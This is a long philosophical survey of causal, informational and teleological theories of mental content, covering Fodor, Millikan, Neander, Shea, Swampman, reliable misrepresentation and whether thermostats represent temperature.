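A more general objection is that the theory gets the order of explanation wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes versions of this objection to William Seager, to Adams and Aizawa, and to several others. D is a set of neurochemical events, so one would expect various things to be able to cause it independently. According to the theory, however, foxes can cause D only because dogs can. The obvious explanation is that D means "dog" and people sometimes mistake foxes for dogs. But then the dependence results from D's meaning, so it can't be what gives D its meaning.

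The objection is about why anything would satisfy Fodor's conditions, even if he can fairly say that they contain no semantic words. To answer it, he needs a mechanism that makes the link from foxes to D depend on the link from dogs to D, whatever D means. Suppose the brain has a detector for a shape that dogs have and foxes seem to have at dusk. If the detector broke, neither animal would cause D, and if it became more precise, only dogs might. This explanation is purely causal, but an engineer could also retune the detector so that foxes triggered it and dogs did not. The mechanism alone therefore does not make either link depend on the other.

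Fodor could answer that retuning the detector to foxes would be a more drastic change. Boghossian's statement of the theory allows for this answer by requiring that situations in which dogs but not foxes cause D be closer to the actual situation than those in which foxes but not dogs cause D. But it is difficult to say what makes one imaginary situation closer than another without relying on what D means.

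Hilary Putnam raised this difficulty for words in *A Theory of Reference*. Soldiers cause people to say "soldier", but so do people who pretend to be soldiers. Fodor's theory requires that real soldiers would still cause people to say the word if pretenders no longer did. Putnam thought that if pretenders no longer did, the most likely reason would be that the word had changed its meaning, and then real soldiers would not cause people to say it either. Fodor could instead imagine people who can always spot a pretender, but such people are very unlike us, and Putnam added that their knowledge would itself require an ability to refer to things.

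Putnam also questioned what Fodor means by a cause. How English speakers talked in the past contributes to every present use of "cat". That influence would remain even if cats stopped causing people to say "cat". But without that past speech, "cat" would probably not be an English word, and cats would not cause anyone to say it. The link from cats to the word therefore depends on the link from past speech, but not the reverse, so by Fodor's conditions "cat" would refer to past speech. The brain's oxygen supply raises the same problem for D, because no dog can cause D without it.

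Putnam assumed that Fodor would exclude such background factors by using "cause" in its everyday sense. When a pressure cooker explodes, people say that the stuck valve caused the explosion, not the absence of holes elsewhere in the pot. Putnam argued that this choice depends on what people are interested in, and being interested in something already involves thinking about it. Fodor replied that geologists and biologists also talk about causes, and that their subjects do not depend on anyone's thoughts. The explosion and everything that contributed to it don't depend on anyone's thoughts either, but that does not explain why the valve counts as a cause and the solid metal does not. Fodor needs a distinction of that kind to keep oxygen out of D's content.

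## What a state is for

Fodor's voltmeter can give a wrong reading because it is for measuring voltage. Teleological theories of content, or teleosemantics, apply the same idea to mental states. What a state represents depends on its function, which is what the state or the mechanism behind it is there to do. A state can then be mistaken much as a heart can fail to pump. If D has the function of occurring when dogs are present, it misrepresents when a fox sets it off, however often that happens.

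Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, illustrate what statistics leave out with the example of a person who puts on glasses that flip the view and at first reaches left for an object on the right. The person's visual states depend on the scene as closely as anyone else's, so they carry as much information about where the object is. Covariation therefore gives no reason to call them wrong. A theorist who appeals to function can call them wrong, on the grounds that they are there to guide reaching and now guide it to the wrong place.

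### Functions without a designer

A column of mercury in a glass tube can measure pressure or temperature. In a barometer, air pressure holds up a column of about 760 millimeters. But mercury expands as it warms, so a rise of 10 °C lengthens the column by about 1.4 millimeters even at constant pressure. This extra length is an error if the column is being used to measure pressure. Someone who kept the pressure constant could use the same tube to measure temperature, and then any change in pressure would cause an error. Which reading is right depends on what the column is for, and the physical properties of the mercury don't determine that.

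A theory of content needs functions that nobody has assigned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that most theorists base them on a history of selection. Roughly, the function of hearts is to pump blood because pumping blood helped past animals survive and reproduce, which is partly why animals have hearts today. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that is not their function because the noise did not help animals survive or reproduce. On this definition, a damaged organ keeps its function even if it can no longer perform it. Robert Cummins instead defined a part's function as its contribution to what the whole system does. Defenders of the historical definition reply that his definition does not adequately explain malfunction.

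A trait's function can change. A penguin's flippers evolved from wings that were for flying, so some philosophers count only recent selection when deciding what a trait is for. Evolution cannot directly explain thoughts about refrigerators, so most teleological theorists allow learning to create functions too. Rewards can preserve a response much as survival preserves an organ.

### How a state arises

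In his later work, Dretske held that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Indicating, like other natural meaning, cannot be false, but a state with the function of indicating dogs can fail to do so. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argued that learning can create such functions. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever when a light is on, and one of its internal states occurs only when the light is on. Because this state indicates the light, training makes it trigger the pressing. Indicating the light then becomes the state's function, and the state misrepresents if it later occurs when the light is off.

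It can be hard to say what a state's function is. Dretske's example is a marine bacterium that has an internal magnet and is killed by oxygen. The magnet lines up with the Earth's field and leads the bacterium down to mud that contains little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium may swim up and die. This is a mistake if the internal magnet's function is to indicate where there is little oxygen. But if its function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, it has worked correctly. The bacterium's ancestors reached the mud by following the field, so their history supports both descriptions of the magnet's function.

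Neander's theory also starts from what produces a state. It holds that a perceptual state represents what the system that produces it has the function of responding to. To exclude nearer causes, such as the pattern on the retina, Neander adds that evolution favored responding to the pattern as a means of responding to the object, not the reverse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ganson objects that people judge distance partly from cues that are statistically correlated with it but have no causal connection to it. Neander's causal requirement makes it hard to explain how states that rely on those cues represent distance.

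### How a state is used

Ruth Millikan treats every representation as a message between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it. Evolution or learning has shaped the two to work together. For example, a beaver that notices danger slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers dive for cover. Past dives helped beavers survive because there was danger at the time and place of the splash. On Millikan's theory, the splash therefore means there is danger there and then. Messages can also vary systematically, as when the direction and length of a honeybee's dance correspond to the direction and distance of nectar. Other bees find the nectar because of this correspondence. In an animal's brain, the producer might be the visual system and the consumer the mechanism that controls snapping at prey.

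Millikan's theory does not require a close statistical tie between a signal and what it represents. Even if only one beaver's tail splash in ten follows a real threat, the splash still means danger, and diving may still be worthwhile because a needless dive does little harm. The theory also offers an answer to the distality problem. A frog's visual state represents food, rather than the light from a fly or the image on the frog's retina, because only the fly nourishes the frog.

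However, snapping was useful only if the frog had oxygen as well as food, and the frog's state presumably does not mean that there is oxygen. Defenders of Millikan reply that oxygen is present whether or not the state occurs, so it is not specific to the state. Infection is harder to exclude. An infected fly would have harmed the frog, so Neander objected that, on Millikan's theory, the state should mean "food that is not infected". Millikan answered that the visual system receives no signs that carry information about infection, so it cannot have the function of producing states that correspond to uninfected food. But the visual system detects nutritional value no more directly than it detects infection. If a small dark shape is a sign of food because the two usually went together, it is unclear why the shape is not also a sign of healthy food, since most flies were healthy.

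### Ramsey's chicken and success semantics

In 1927, Frank Ramsey linked content to use in *Facts and Propositions*, a symposium with G. E. Moore. His example was a chicken that, like one Ogden and Richards discussed, refuses to eat a kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences. Ramsey suggested that we can call this a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous, because refusing them is useful if and only if they are poisonous. If they are not, the chicken misses a meal. More generally, a set of actions can count as a belief that p if p is necessary and sufficient for the actions to be useful, and the belief is true if p.

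Ramsey needed an account of content because he thought there was little to say about truth. In his view, "It is true that Caesar was murdered" means no more than that Caesar was murdered. *Prospects for an Objective Pragmatism* (Klemick 2017) explains that Ramsey held a belief to be true if it is a belief that p, and p. The difficulty is explaining what makes it a belief that p, and he could not use truth to do that without circularity. He applied the proposal only to simple beliefs like the chicken's. He then turned to beliefs that people express in words, though he still thought their importance lay in their causes and, above all, their effects.

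An action can also be useful for an unrelated reason. Suppose the caterpillar is harmless, but a hawk would have caught the chicken if it had stopped to eat. Refusing the caterpillar was still useful. Millikan can deal with this case because past refusals did not normally help by saving chickens from hawks.

In 1990, J. T. Whyte developed Ramsey's idea into success semantics, on which a belief's content is the condition that makes actions based on it succeed. David Papineau combined this with an account of functions, on which a desire represents the effect that evolution or learning favored it for producing. A belief's content is, roughly, whatever guarantees that acting on the belief will satisfy the desires that work with it. If someone wants food and a belief makes them go to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because going there will satisfy the desire if there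 is.

People almost never act on a single belief, though. The person also has to be right about where the fridge is and whether they can walk there. Papineau proposed working out what would make whole sets of beliefs succeed, and comparing the sets to find what each belief contributes. But even if all the beliefs are true, the action may fail because of something the person has no beliefs about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Papineau's account needs a further change, but that it is unclear what.

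Papineau also has difficulty explaining what new desires are about. No process of selection has favored a wish to bury a broken iPhone under a magnolia tree. He could say that the wish combines concepts that got their content from simpler beliefs and desires, but he would have to explain in detail how those simpler states fix the content of each concept.

### The toad and the cardboard strip

Toads are a good test because biologists know in detail what makes them try to catch something. Jörg-Peter Ewert, a German neurobiologist, began studying this in the early 1960s. He put a toad in a glass cylinder, moved pieces of cardboard past it and counted how often it turned to catch them. Toads responded more when he lengthened a small square in the direction it moved, up to a point, and less when he lengthened it across that direction. A toad therefore tries to catch a strip that moves lengthwise,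 as a worm does, but not the same strip when it moves sideways.

Ewert and his colleagues also recorded from the toad's T5(2) cells. When a 2.5 by 20 millimeter strip moved lengthwise, a cell fired a strong burst just before the toad turned towards the strip. When the strip moved sideways, the cell fired very weakly and the toad did not try to catch it. After the researchers damaged the pretectum, a nearby region that normally inhibits these cells, the cell fired strongly at the sideways strip too, and the toad turned to catch it.

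Philosophers more often discuss a frog that snaps at flies, and they disagree about whether its visual state represents a fly, frog food, or a small, dark, moving thing. Neander chooses the small, dark, moving thing. Evolution can favor a visual system only for responses it can make, and the frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement, not to nutritional value. By the same reasoning, the toad's visual state represents something small and elongated that moves lengthwise.

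Millikan says the frog's state is about food, because snapping helped frogs in the past by getting them food. An edible beetle would have helped a frog as much as a fly did. Papineau's most recent version of his theory, which also covers animals without beliefs and desires, seems to imply the same.

On Dretske's theory, the frog's state could be about flies if every small, dark, moving thing where the frog's ancestors lived was a fly, because the state would then have indicated flies. But it would also have indicated food and small, dark, moving things, so Dretske would need some further reason to say that the state is about flies in particular.

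These answers differ about when a toad makes a mistake:

| If T5(2) firing means | Cardboard strip moving lengthwise | Worm that the toad cannot digest | Strip moving sideways, after the brain damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Small, elongated thing moving lengthwise" | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |
| "Worm" | Mistaken | Correct | Mistaken |
| "Toad food" | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |

Neander's theory implies that a healthy toad that snaps at cardboard has seen correctly. This may seem odd, but she can say that its attempt to eat fails at a later stage, when what it has correctly seen turns out not to be food. The toad with the damaged pretectum does misrepresent the strip, even by Neander's standard, because its cells fire when the strip has the wrong orientation. The content therefore does not have to be "fly" or "frog food" for the animal to make mistakes, as some early writers thought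 it did.

Experience can also change what a toad responds to. Wang and Ewert, in *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*, suggest that habituation, a gradual loss of response to something repeated, may stop toads from repeatedly approaching windblown leaves. Toads that were often fed mealworms from an experimenter's hand came to treat large moving objects, including the hand, as prey. Neander would presumably have to count the response to the hand as a mistake if only evolution creates functions. But if learning creates them too, the toad's state may have acquired a broader content, because responding to the hand brought food.

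### Properties that always go together

Fodor objected that natural selection cannot determine what the frog's state is about. Suppose that every small, dark, moving thing in the ancestral pond was a fly and every fly was food. Frogs that snapped at flies, at food or at small, dark, moving things would all have caught the same meals and left the same number of offspring. Their history therefore seems to support all three contents equally.

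A common reply uses a distinction that Elliott Sober illustrated with a toy. Balls of different sizes fall through a series of holes, and only the smallest reach the bottom. The smallest balls are all green, so the toy selects green balls, but it selects them because of their size. They would still fall through if someone painted them red. Similarly, natural selection can favor a trait because of one property and not another, even if the two always occur together.

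We can apply the same test to the frog. A white fly might not set off the frog's visual state, although it would be food, while a dark plastic pellet would set off the state but would not feed the frog. The fly's appearance explains why the state occurred, and its nutritional value explains why snapping helped. Being a fly mattered only because flies have that appearance and are food. Sober's distinction therefore gives a reason for rejecting "fly", but not for choosing between Neander and Millikan.

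The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts how Paul Pietroski separated the two stages further with an imaginary species, the kimu. The kimu are color-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because it keeps the kimu away from them. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are no snorf nearby. Pietroski thought it plainly means that something is red. The kimu may never have seen a snorf, and they would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag.

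Millikan accepts the result. She points out that a tortoise can't see nutritional value either, and asks how it could think of something as food if states represented only the properties that cause them. Carolyn Price adds that avoiding the snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see red. But people can easily understand an animal that climbs a hill because it likes what it sees there, so Price's point does not seem to be a strong reason to include the snorf in the explanation.

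Neander and Schulte rely instead on the science of vision. Mainstream theories hold that a visual system represents an object's surface features before it represents anything less visible, such as whether the object is food. Millikan's theory seems to leave out the first step in toads and frogs. This is a good reason to prefer Neander's answer for T5(2) cells if the aim is to explain how toads see. But other states in the toad, closer to its decision to snap or swallow, may still represent food.

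### Swampman

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks home, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson argued that this Swampman cannot recognize anyone, because it has never met anyone, and that it does not mean anything by the sounds it makes.

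Teleological theories seem to have the same consequence. No process of selection or learning produced Swampman's brain states, so they have no functions and therefore no content. Similarly, Swampman's heart pumps blood, but that is not its function. Many people find it hard to believe that something physically identical to a thinking person could have no thoughts.

One reply is that these theories try to discover what thoughts actually are, not what people can imagine. Water is H₂O even if we can imagine a liquid that looks and tastes like it but has a different chemical makeup. Similarly, thoughts might depend on history even if nobody would have guessed it. This reply would be stronger if scientific explanations clearly required the history. If the lightning had made a copy of a toad, the copy's T5(2) cells would fire when it saw a worm and make it snap. A neurobiologist who did not know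 where the copy came from could explain its behavior exactly as Ewert explained that of ordinary toads.

Swampman would also start without content on two theories that don't rely on functions. Ogden and Richards described expectations that depend on past experience, and Rupert counts only what has actually caused a thinker's mental terms.

### Shea's theory

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) allows content to begin sooner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shea identifies three features that normally go together in a system that represents things:

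1. The system produces an outcome robustly, which means in response to different inputs and in different conditions.
2. Something has stabilized this outcome, such as natural selection, learning or the fact that it has helped the system itself to persist.
3. The system achieves the outcome by exploiting relations between its internal states and the world.

The relation may be covariation, as when a cell fires more often if a worm is present. It may also be a similarity of structure, as when the links between cells in a rat's brain match the layout of places it has visited, which the rat could use to find a shortcut. Roughly, the states represent whatever the exploited relation connects them to, if that connection explains how the system achieves its outcomes.

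To have the function of representing something, a state must do more than carry useful information about it. Baker and colleagues point out that the signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain must process them further before it can easily use that information. A state could also carry useful information in a convenient form without affecting behavior. On Shea's theory, information gives a state content only if it helps achieve an outcome.

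The robustness requirement excludes some very simple systems. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not meet it, while one that also closes them when the light changes barely meets it. The boundary is therefore gradual, and the second plant would still have to meet the other conditions for anything in it to represent the weather.

Swampman would have no stabilized outcomes at first. But if it ate because it saw food, and eating kept it alive, its visual states could soon have content, even if it had learned nothing. Shea's theory therefore shortens the period without thoughts but does not remove it.

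### Whether the theories presuppose what they explain

Teleological theories are meant to explain content without presupposing any. In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) argues that they cannot do this for the first representations. Wu accepts that natural selection presupposes no content. But on these theories, a state is eligible for content only if the rest of the system uses it in the right way to guide behavior, and Wu thinks that a system organized like this already represents. Explaining the first representation this way would be like explaining the first replicator by genetic replication. Wu makes the same charge against Shea, who requires a state to belong to a suitable architecture. The charge concerns only how representation began, and Wu allows that the theories may be right about what existing representations mean.

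A defender could answer with the example of a single-celled organism that makes a chemical when light strikes it. Suppose a mutation causes the chemical to turn the cell towards the light. Food is more plentiful near the surface, so cells with the mutation leave more descendants. After many generations, the chemical has the function of guiding the cell to food. Chemistry and reproduction explain each step, and no earlier cell had to use the chemical as a representation.

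Wu would probably reply that this explains a useful chemical reaction but not why the chemical represents anything. Millikan would answer that its history of use makes it a representation. They disagree partly about how much a representation has to do. Wu has in mind states whose errors count as failures within the system's own organization, not just in the judgment of an observer. If a lamp on the seabed lures the cell away from its food, Millikan would count this as a misrepresentation, but nothing in the cell need register the error. Selection for turning towards light does not by itself explain how cells came to have states whose errors they can detect.

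## Thoughts about things that cannot act on us

Most of the theories described so far explain what a state is about by what has acted on the thinker or the thinker's ancestors. But people also think about unicorns, which never existed, and about Vulcan, a planet that some nineteenth-century astronomers believed lay between Mercury and the Sun. They think about tomorrow's weather, which has not happened yet, and about the number seven, which cannot act on anyone.

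The quickest answer is that a causal theory gives only a sufficient condition for content, so thoughts about things that cannot act on us may get their content in another way. Fodor could give this answer about patients with electrodes in their brains, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Stampe and Dretske also stated their theories as sufficient conditions. The answer is somewhat justified for numbers, since abstract objects are quite unlike dogs and planets. The Encyclopedia describes it as ad hoc for unicorns, which would be physical objects if they existed.

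### Unicorns and Vulcan

A causal theorist can say more about unicorns by treating the thought of one as a compound, perhaps of representations of a horse, a horn and one thing having another. Horses and horns act on people, so a causal theory can cover the parts. Ogden and Richards explained the idea of a phoenix in a similar way, but they never worked out how the parts combine into a single thought, and anyone who gives this answer has to explain that too.

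Vulcan would need a compound such as "the planet that orbits inside Mercury's path and disturbs it". This is a description, and philosophers turned to causal theories partly because descriptions seemed unable to explain what thoughts are about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an objection from Putnam and the philosopher Saul Kripke that people often know too little about a thing to describe it uniquely, or have false beliefs about it. Many people believe that tomatoes are vegetables and not fruit, but they are still thinking about tomatoes. Similarly, someone may remember only that Vulcan was a planet that astronomers were wrong about, which may be true of other supposed planets too. Other people's use of the name presumably connects this person to Vulcan, but the history of that use leads back to an astronomer's calculations and not to a planet.

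Fodor instead answered that laws can link properties that nothing has. It may be a law that a bridge of a certain design collapses under 50 tonnes, even if nobody ever builds one. It could also be a law that unicorns cause a certain mental state, even though there are no unicorns. This does not help with Vulcan, because laws connect properties and Vulcan would be an individual. It also conflicts with the condition Fodor added to deal with the imaginary liquid on Pluto. That condition requires that things of the right kind have actually caused the state at some time, and no unicorn has.

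All the state's other causal links would also have to depend on the law about unicorns. But pictures, stories and toys cause people to think of unicorns, and the pictures and stories would probably still do so if people were unable to recognize a real unicorn.

### Tomorrow's weather

Tomorrow's rain cannot cause a farmer to expect it today. But the expectation could be a compound whose parts all have past causes, since the farmer has often been out in the rain and has lived through many days that followed other days. If no rain falls, the thought still has its content and is false. This answer seems good if the theorist adds a rule that connects the thought to the day on which it occurs. Past causes alone cannot settle which day the farmer has in mind, because "tomorrow" refers to a different day each time.

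A theory that relies on covariation might not need a compound representation to explain a thought about something that cannot act on us. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, points out that a state can keep track of something that does not cause it. A migrating bird can keep track of a place by responding to the magnetic field there. Similarly, a state in an animal might keep track of tomorrow's storm by responding to today's fall in air pressure.

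However, the state would covary more closely with the fall in pressure than with the storm. For example, it might occur only when the pressure falls, but be followed by a storm only 70% of the time. This is like the distality problem, except that the unwanted candidate, the fall in pressure, comes before the state and the storm comes after it. Millikan's theory handles this case better, because the state can be about the storm if it makes the animal take shelter and sheltering helped the animal's ancestors because storms followed.

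### Numbers, "not" and "and"

People can think about the number 10¹⁰⁰, but nobody has ever encountered that many things, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Small numbers are easier to connect to a cause, because seven dogs can act on a person, and perhaps groups of seven have an effect that groups of six do not. The meaning of "not" is even harder to connect to a cause than 10¹⁰⁰ is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, causal theorists usually concede that such contents need another explanation, and the encyclopedia suggests that these contents might come from the role a state plays in relation to other states.

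The role of "and" might be that someone who accepts both A and B tends to accept "A and B", and someone who accepts "A and B" tends to accept each part. The role of "not" might be that accepting "not A" tends to make a person reject A, and rejecting A tends to make them accept "not A". These causal links run between states of the thinker, not between a state and the world. A theorist who follows Fodor's rule would have to describe accepting and rejecting without semantic words.

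Such a theory must also allow for errors in reasoning. Suppose someone often forgets to carry when adding long columns of figures. If their habits determine what "+" means to them, it may mean an operation slightly different from addition, for which their answers are correct. The disjunction problem therefore arises for errors in reasoning too. The theorist must also explain why inference determines the content of "not" but not of "dog", since people draw many inferences about dogs too.

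Thoughts about themselves raise a similar difficulty. Someone might think, "LSD caused this very thought." The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses Todd Buras's argument that some thoughts are not about their causes, because a thought like this is about itself and nothing causes itself. A causal theorist can reply that the whole thought gets its content from its parts, but "this very thought", like "tomorrow", then needs its own rule for what it refers to.

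In the thought that no unicorn will come to the zoo tomorrow, causes could fix the contents of "horse", "horn" and "zoo", but not of "no" or "tomorrow". They also could not explain how the parts fit together.

### The morning star and the evening star

Thoughts about Hesperus differ from thoughts about Phosphorus, even though they have the same cause. Hesperus is Venus as people see it in the evening, and Phosphorus is Venus as they see it in the morning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, the logician Gottlob Frege proposed in 1892 that two concepts can refer to the same thing but differ in what he called sense, the way each presents it. The sense of "Hesperus" might be "the star that appears in the evening". Someone can have both concepts without realizing that they refer to the same planet.

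A causal theorist might point out that the two thoughts have different causal routes, one from evening sightings and the other from morning sightings. But if that difference is part of what the thoughts represent, the distality problem returns, because the thoughts then seem to be about two appearances and not about Venus.

A more promising view is that the person has two internal states with the same content. Venus causes both, but each is connected to different further states, so the person can accept a sentence that contains one and reject a sentence that contains the other. This explains the person's behavior, but it gives the belief that Hesperus is Phosphorus the same content as the belief that Hesperus is Hesperus, although the first was a discovery in astronomy and the second is trivial. The theorist has to say that people made the discovery by connecting two states, without representing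 anything new.

Other philosophers combine causes with descriptions. Putnam imagined a planet whose rivers contain a liquid that looks like water but is chemically different. People there would describe it exactly as we describe water, but they would be thinking about a different liquid. John Searle proposed including the cause in the description, so that "water" means something like "the stuff causing my experience of a clear, drinkable liquid". "Water" then refers to the right liquid on each planet, and two descriptions can still refer to one thing. But this seems to require that anyone who thinks about water can also think about causes and experiences, which infants probably cannot do. A causal theory would also have to explain the concepts of cause and experience.

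### Content from conscious experience

Horgan and Tienson (2002) argue that some thoughts differ in content because they feel different to the thinker. Wherever there is a rabbit there is also a collection of undetached rabbit parts, so the two have the same effects on people. W. V. Quine doubted that anything settles which of them someone means. Horgan and Tienson think a person's own experience settles it, because thinking that rabbits have tails feels different from thinking about collections of rabbit parts.

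They ask us to imagine a creature whose experience is exactly like ours throughout its existence, and to assume nothing else about it. It could be a brain in a vat. If a person seems to see a picture hanging crooked, the creature does too. In both cases the experience is accurate only if there is a picture in front of them and it is crooked. Both could also seem to test it with a level and find that an uneven wall had misled them. Horgan and Tienson conclude that the two share this content, whatever their surroundings are like. Their argument is:

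1. Some content depends on the character of experience alone.
2. The character of experience depends only on what is inside the thinker.
3. Some content therefore depends only on what is inside the thinker.

They accept that referring to a particular thing requires a relation to it. A brain in a vat can have thoughts that seem to it to be about Bill Clinton, but those thoughts are not about him or anyone else.

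Bailey and Richards (2013) object to the first premise, arguing that nobody has shown that content varies with experience in the way the premise requires. They are especially doubtful about thoughts that are not perceptions. *Phenomenology and Perceptual Content* (2019) also describes the objection that Horgan and Tienson do not make clear which kind of content they mean.

Dretske and Michael Tye reject the second premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they hold that the character of an experience comes from what it represents, which depends on the thinker's surroundings. On their view, seeing red feels the way it does because the state tracks something about surfaces, so a brain that had never been in contact with surfaces might not have the experience at all.

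Horgan and Tienson support their second premise by arguing that the world affects experience only through nerve signals, so the same signals from another source would produce the same experience. This argument is not conclusive. A tiger affects mud only by pressing on it, and a metal stamp could leave the same mark, but the stamp's mark would not be a tiger's footprint. Dretske and Tye could say that experiences of red depend on their source in a similar way. But if the source has to lie in the past, Swampman would have no experience of red when he first looked at a tomato, which is even harder to believe than that he would have no thoughts about tomatoes.

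Kriegel (2013) takes a middle position in *Two Notions of Mental Representation*. He thinks theories based on what a state tracks might explain what he calls objective representation, but need at least a supplement to explain subjective representation, which is roughly representation from the thinker's point of view.

### States that are always wrong in the same way

Dretske and Tye assume that an experience of red represents whatever it tracks, but Mendelovici argues that it might not. She starts from the statistical distinction between reliability, which means that a test gives the same result each time, and validity, which means that it measures what it should. A college entrance test meant to measure aptitude might reliably measure hours of preparation instead. Similarly, a mental state might occur in the same circumstances each time and be false each time.

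Suppose that tomatoes do not have the simple red color they seem to have, and that their surfaces merely reflect some wavelengths of light more than others. Every experience of a tomato as red would then be mistaken, and always in the same way. In *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* (Mendelovici 2016), she gives three conditions for a state to reliably misrepresent a property in an organism:

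1. the state represents the property;
2. every time the organism uses the state to attribute the property to something, it is wrong;
3. these attributions reliably occur together with some type of condition in the world.

A state like this can be useful. Someone who always sees their car as red can find it in a car park whether or not it is really red. On a teleological theory, however, the state represents whatever made it useful to the person's ancestors. If that was the way surfaces reflect light, the state is true. A change of environment could make a state false for a time, but if its new cause is useful too, the state will eventually come to represent that cause through selection.

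Fodor's theory has the same consequence for a different reason. For the state to be about colors, the link from reflecting surfaces to the state would have to depend on a link from colors to the state. The test is whether surfaces would still cause the state in the nearest situation where colors do not. If there are no colors, that is the actual situation, and surfaces do cause the state in it. Fodor could appeal to a law about colors that has no instances, but Mendelovici finds it implausible that such a law would be more basic than a link that operates every day.

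Mendelovici gives two reasons why a theory of content should not rule out such states. The first is that they might explain people's behavior. For example, people can recognize a dictionary in the dark by its weight, but they may wrongly infer that it would be just as hard to lift on the Moon. They might infer this because their experience represents heaviness as belonging to the dictionary alone, when it also depends on the Earth. Or the experience might be accurate, and the mistake might lie in a separate belief that weight is the same everywhere. She allows for other explanations, but thinks evidence about the particular case should decide between them.

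Her second reason is that it would be too easy to prove that colors exist. We could note that our experiences of red are useful and then conclude from a theory of content that some things are red, without examining any surfaces.

Artiga (2013), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, defends teleological theories, which can allow for states that are usually false, as Millikan's does for the beaver's splash. Cockroaches, for example, flee when their small hairs detect moving air, though there is generally no predator. A toad raised in a laboratory on nothing but pellets may misrepresent them as prey all its life. Artiga accepts that these theories exclude error that is both constant and useful over many generations. He does not consider this a fault, because if a state represents whatever explains why evolution favored it, it cannot represent something else. Mendelovici replies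 that a consequence can count against a theory no matter how directly it follows.

Artiga also thinks that inferring what existed from what people represent is normal in science. For example, critics doubt that humans evolved an innate fear of spiders, because only about 0.1% of the 35,000 kinds are poisonous. Mendelovici answers that these critics are asking whether the fear was useful, not whether it was accurate. If color experiences turned out to track nothing, Artiga would conclude that they are not representations. But Mendelovici points out that the thought that nothing is colored would then have no content either, so nobody could think it even if it were true.

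A defender of causal theories can better reply that colors are ways of reflecting light, and that experiences of red represent them correctly. Mendelovici responds that we have other evidence about content, including introspection and behavior, and that causal theorists rely on it themselves. They consider the disjunction problem a problem only because they already believe that a thought of a dog does not mean "dog or fox". This is a good argument, although it is much more obvious that "dog" excludes foxes than that "red" excludes a way of reflecting light.

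A causal theory that gives only a sufficient condition need not cover all content, so it can allow for the content Horgan and Tienson describe, which needs no outside cause. Unicorns, numbers and logical words similarly restrict the theory mainly to simple representations of things and properties that have acted on thinkers or their ancestors. But treating the condition as only sufficient does not answer Mendelovici's example, because the experience of red meets the condition, with reflecting surfaces as the cause. If the experience nevertheless represents a simple color that nothing has, the condition is not sufficient, and the theory is wrong even about states within its restricted scope.

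## Systems with cameras, sensors and bodies

Causal theories work best for simple states caused by nearby things, and many machines have such states. An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals joined back to back. One metal expands more than the other as it warms, so the strip bends. When the room cools to a set temperature, say 20 °C, the strip touches a contact and switches on the heating. The strip's shape depends on the temperature and controls the heating, so we can ask whether it represents the temperature.

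### What a thermostat's strip could be about

By Dretske's 1981 rule, the strip carries the information that the room is colder than 20 °C, as long as we hold fixed that the device works and nobody is tampering with it. It also carries the information that the strip itself is colder than 20 °C. A lit match held under the strip in a cold room would warm the strip without warming the room. The strip would bend away from the contact and the heating would stay off. Its shape would then be mistaken if it means that the room is warm, but correct if it means that the strip is warm.

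Theories based on the strongest statistical tie favor the view that the shape of a thermostat's bimetallic strip represents the strip's own temperature, since the room affects the shape only by warming the strip. Under Fodor's conditions, the shape has no content at all if anyone has ever bent the strip with a finger, because a finger could bend it even if temperature couldn't.

A theory based on function can count the match as a cause of error, because the thermostat's strip is there to keep the room warm. But the strip got this function from an engineer. Theorists who accept only functions that come from evolution or learning have to say that the strip represents nothing, or that its meaning is assigned, like that of a road sign. Shea's theory may allow the strip a meaning that isn't assigned, because the thermostat reaches the same outcome from many starting temperatures. In *The Concept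 of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) take Shea to allow that design, like learning, can create the relevant functions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of what makes a state represent anything at all from that of what makes it represent one thing rather than another. The match raises the second question, but the best-known dispute about thermostats is closer to the first. The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in 1979 that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) replied that any theory that implies this is false, because the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. If thermostats had beliefs, so would telephones and light switches, and the theory could not explain what is special about minds.

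A causal theorist can agree with Searle that the strip has no beliefs and still hold that it represents something. Beliefs can be strong or weak, as Searle pointed out, and they combine with other beliefs and with desires, whereas the strip only operates one switch. The strip could have a very simple content without being anything like a belief, although the theorist then needs to explain what else a belief requires.

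The AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong offered a different diagnosis in *Bridging syntax and semantics empirically*. He considered a thermostat that receives a current along a wire from a thermometer. In a laboratory, the thermostat's internal state tracks both the current and the temperature almost perfectly. In ordinary life, someone may leave the thermometer in the sun or replace the wire, and the state then still tracks the current but not the room's temperature. Armstrong concluded that the thermostat measures current. A person who wanted to know the temperature would move the thermometer into the shade.

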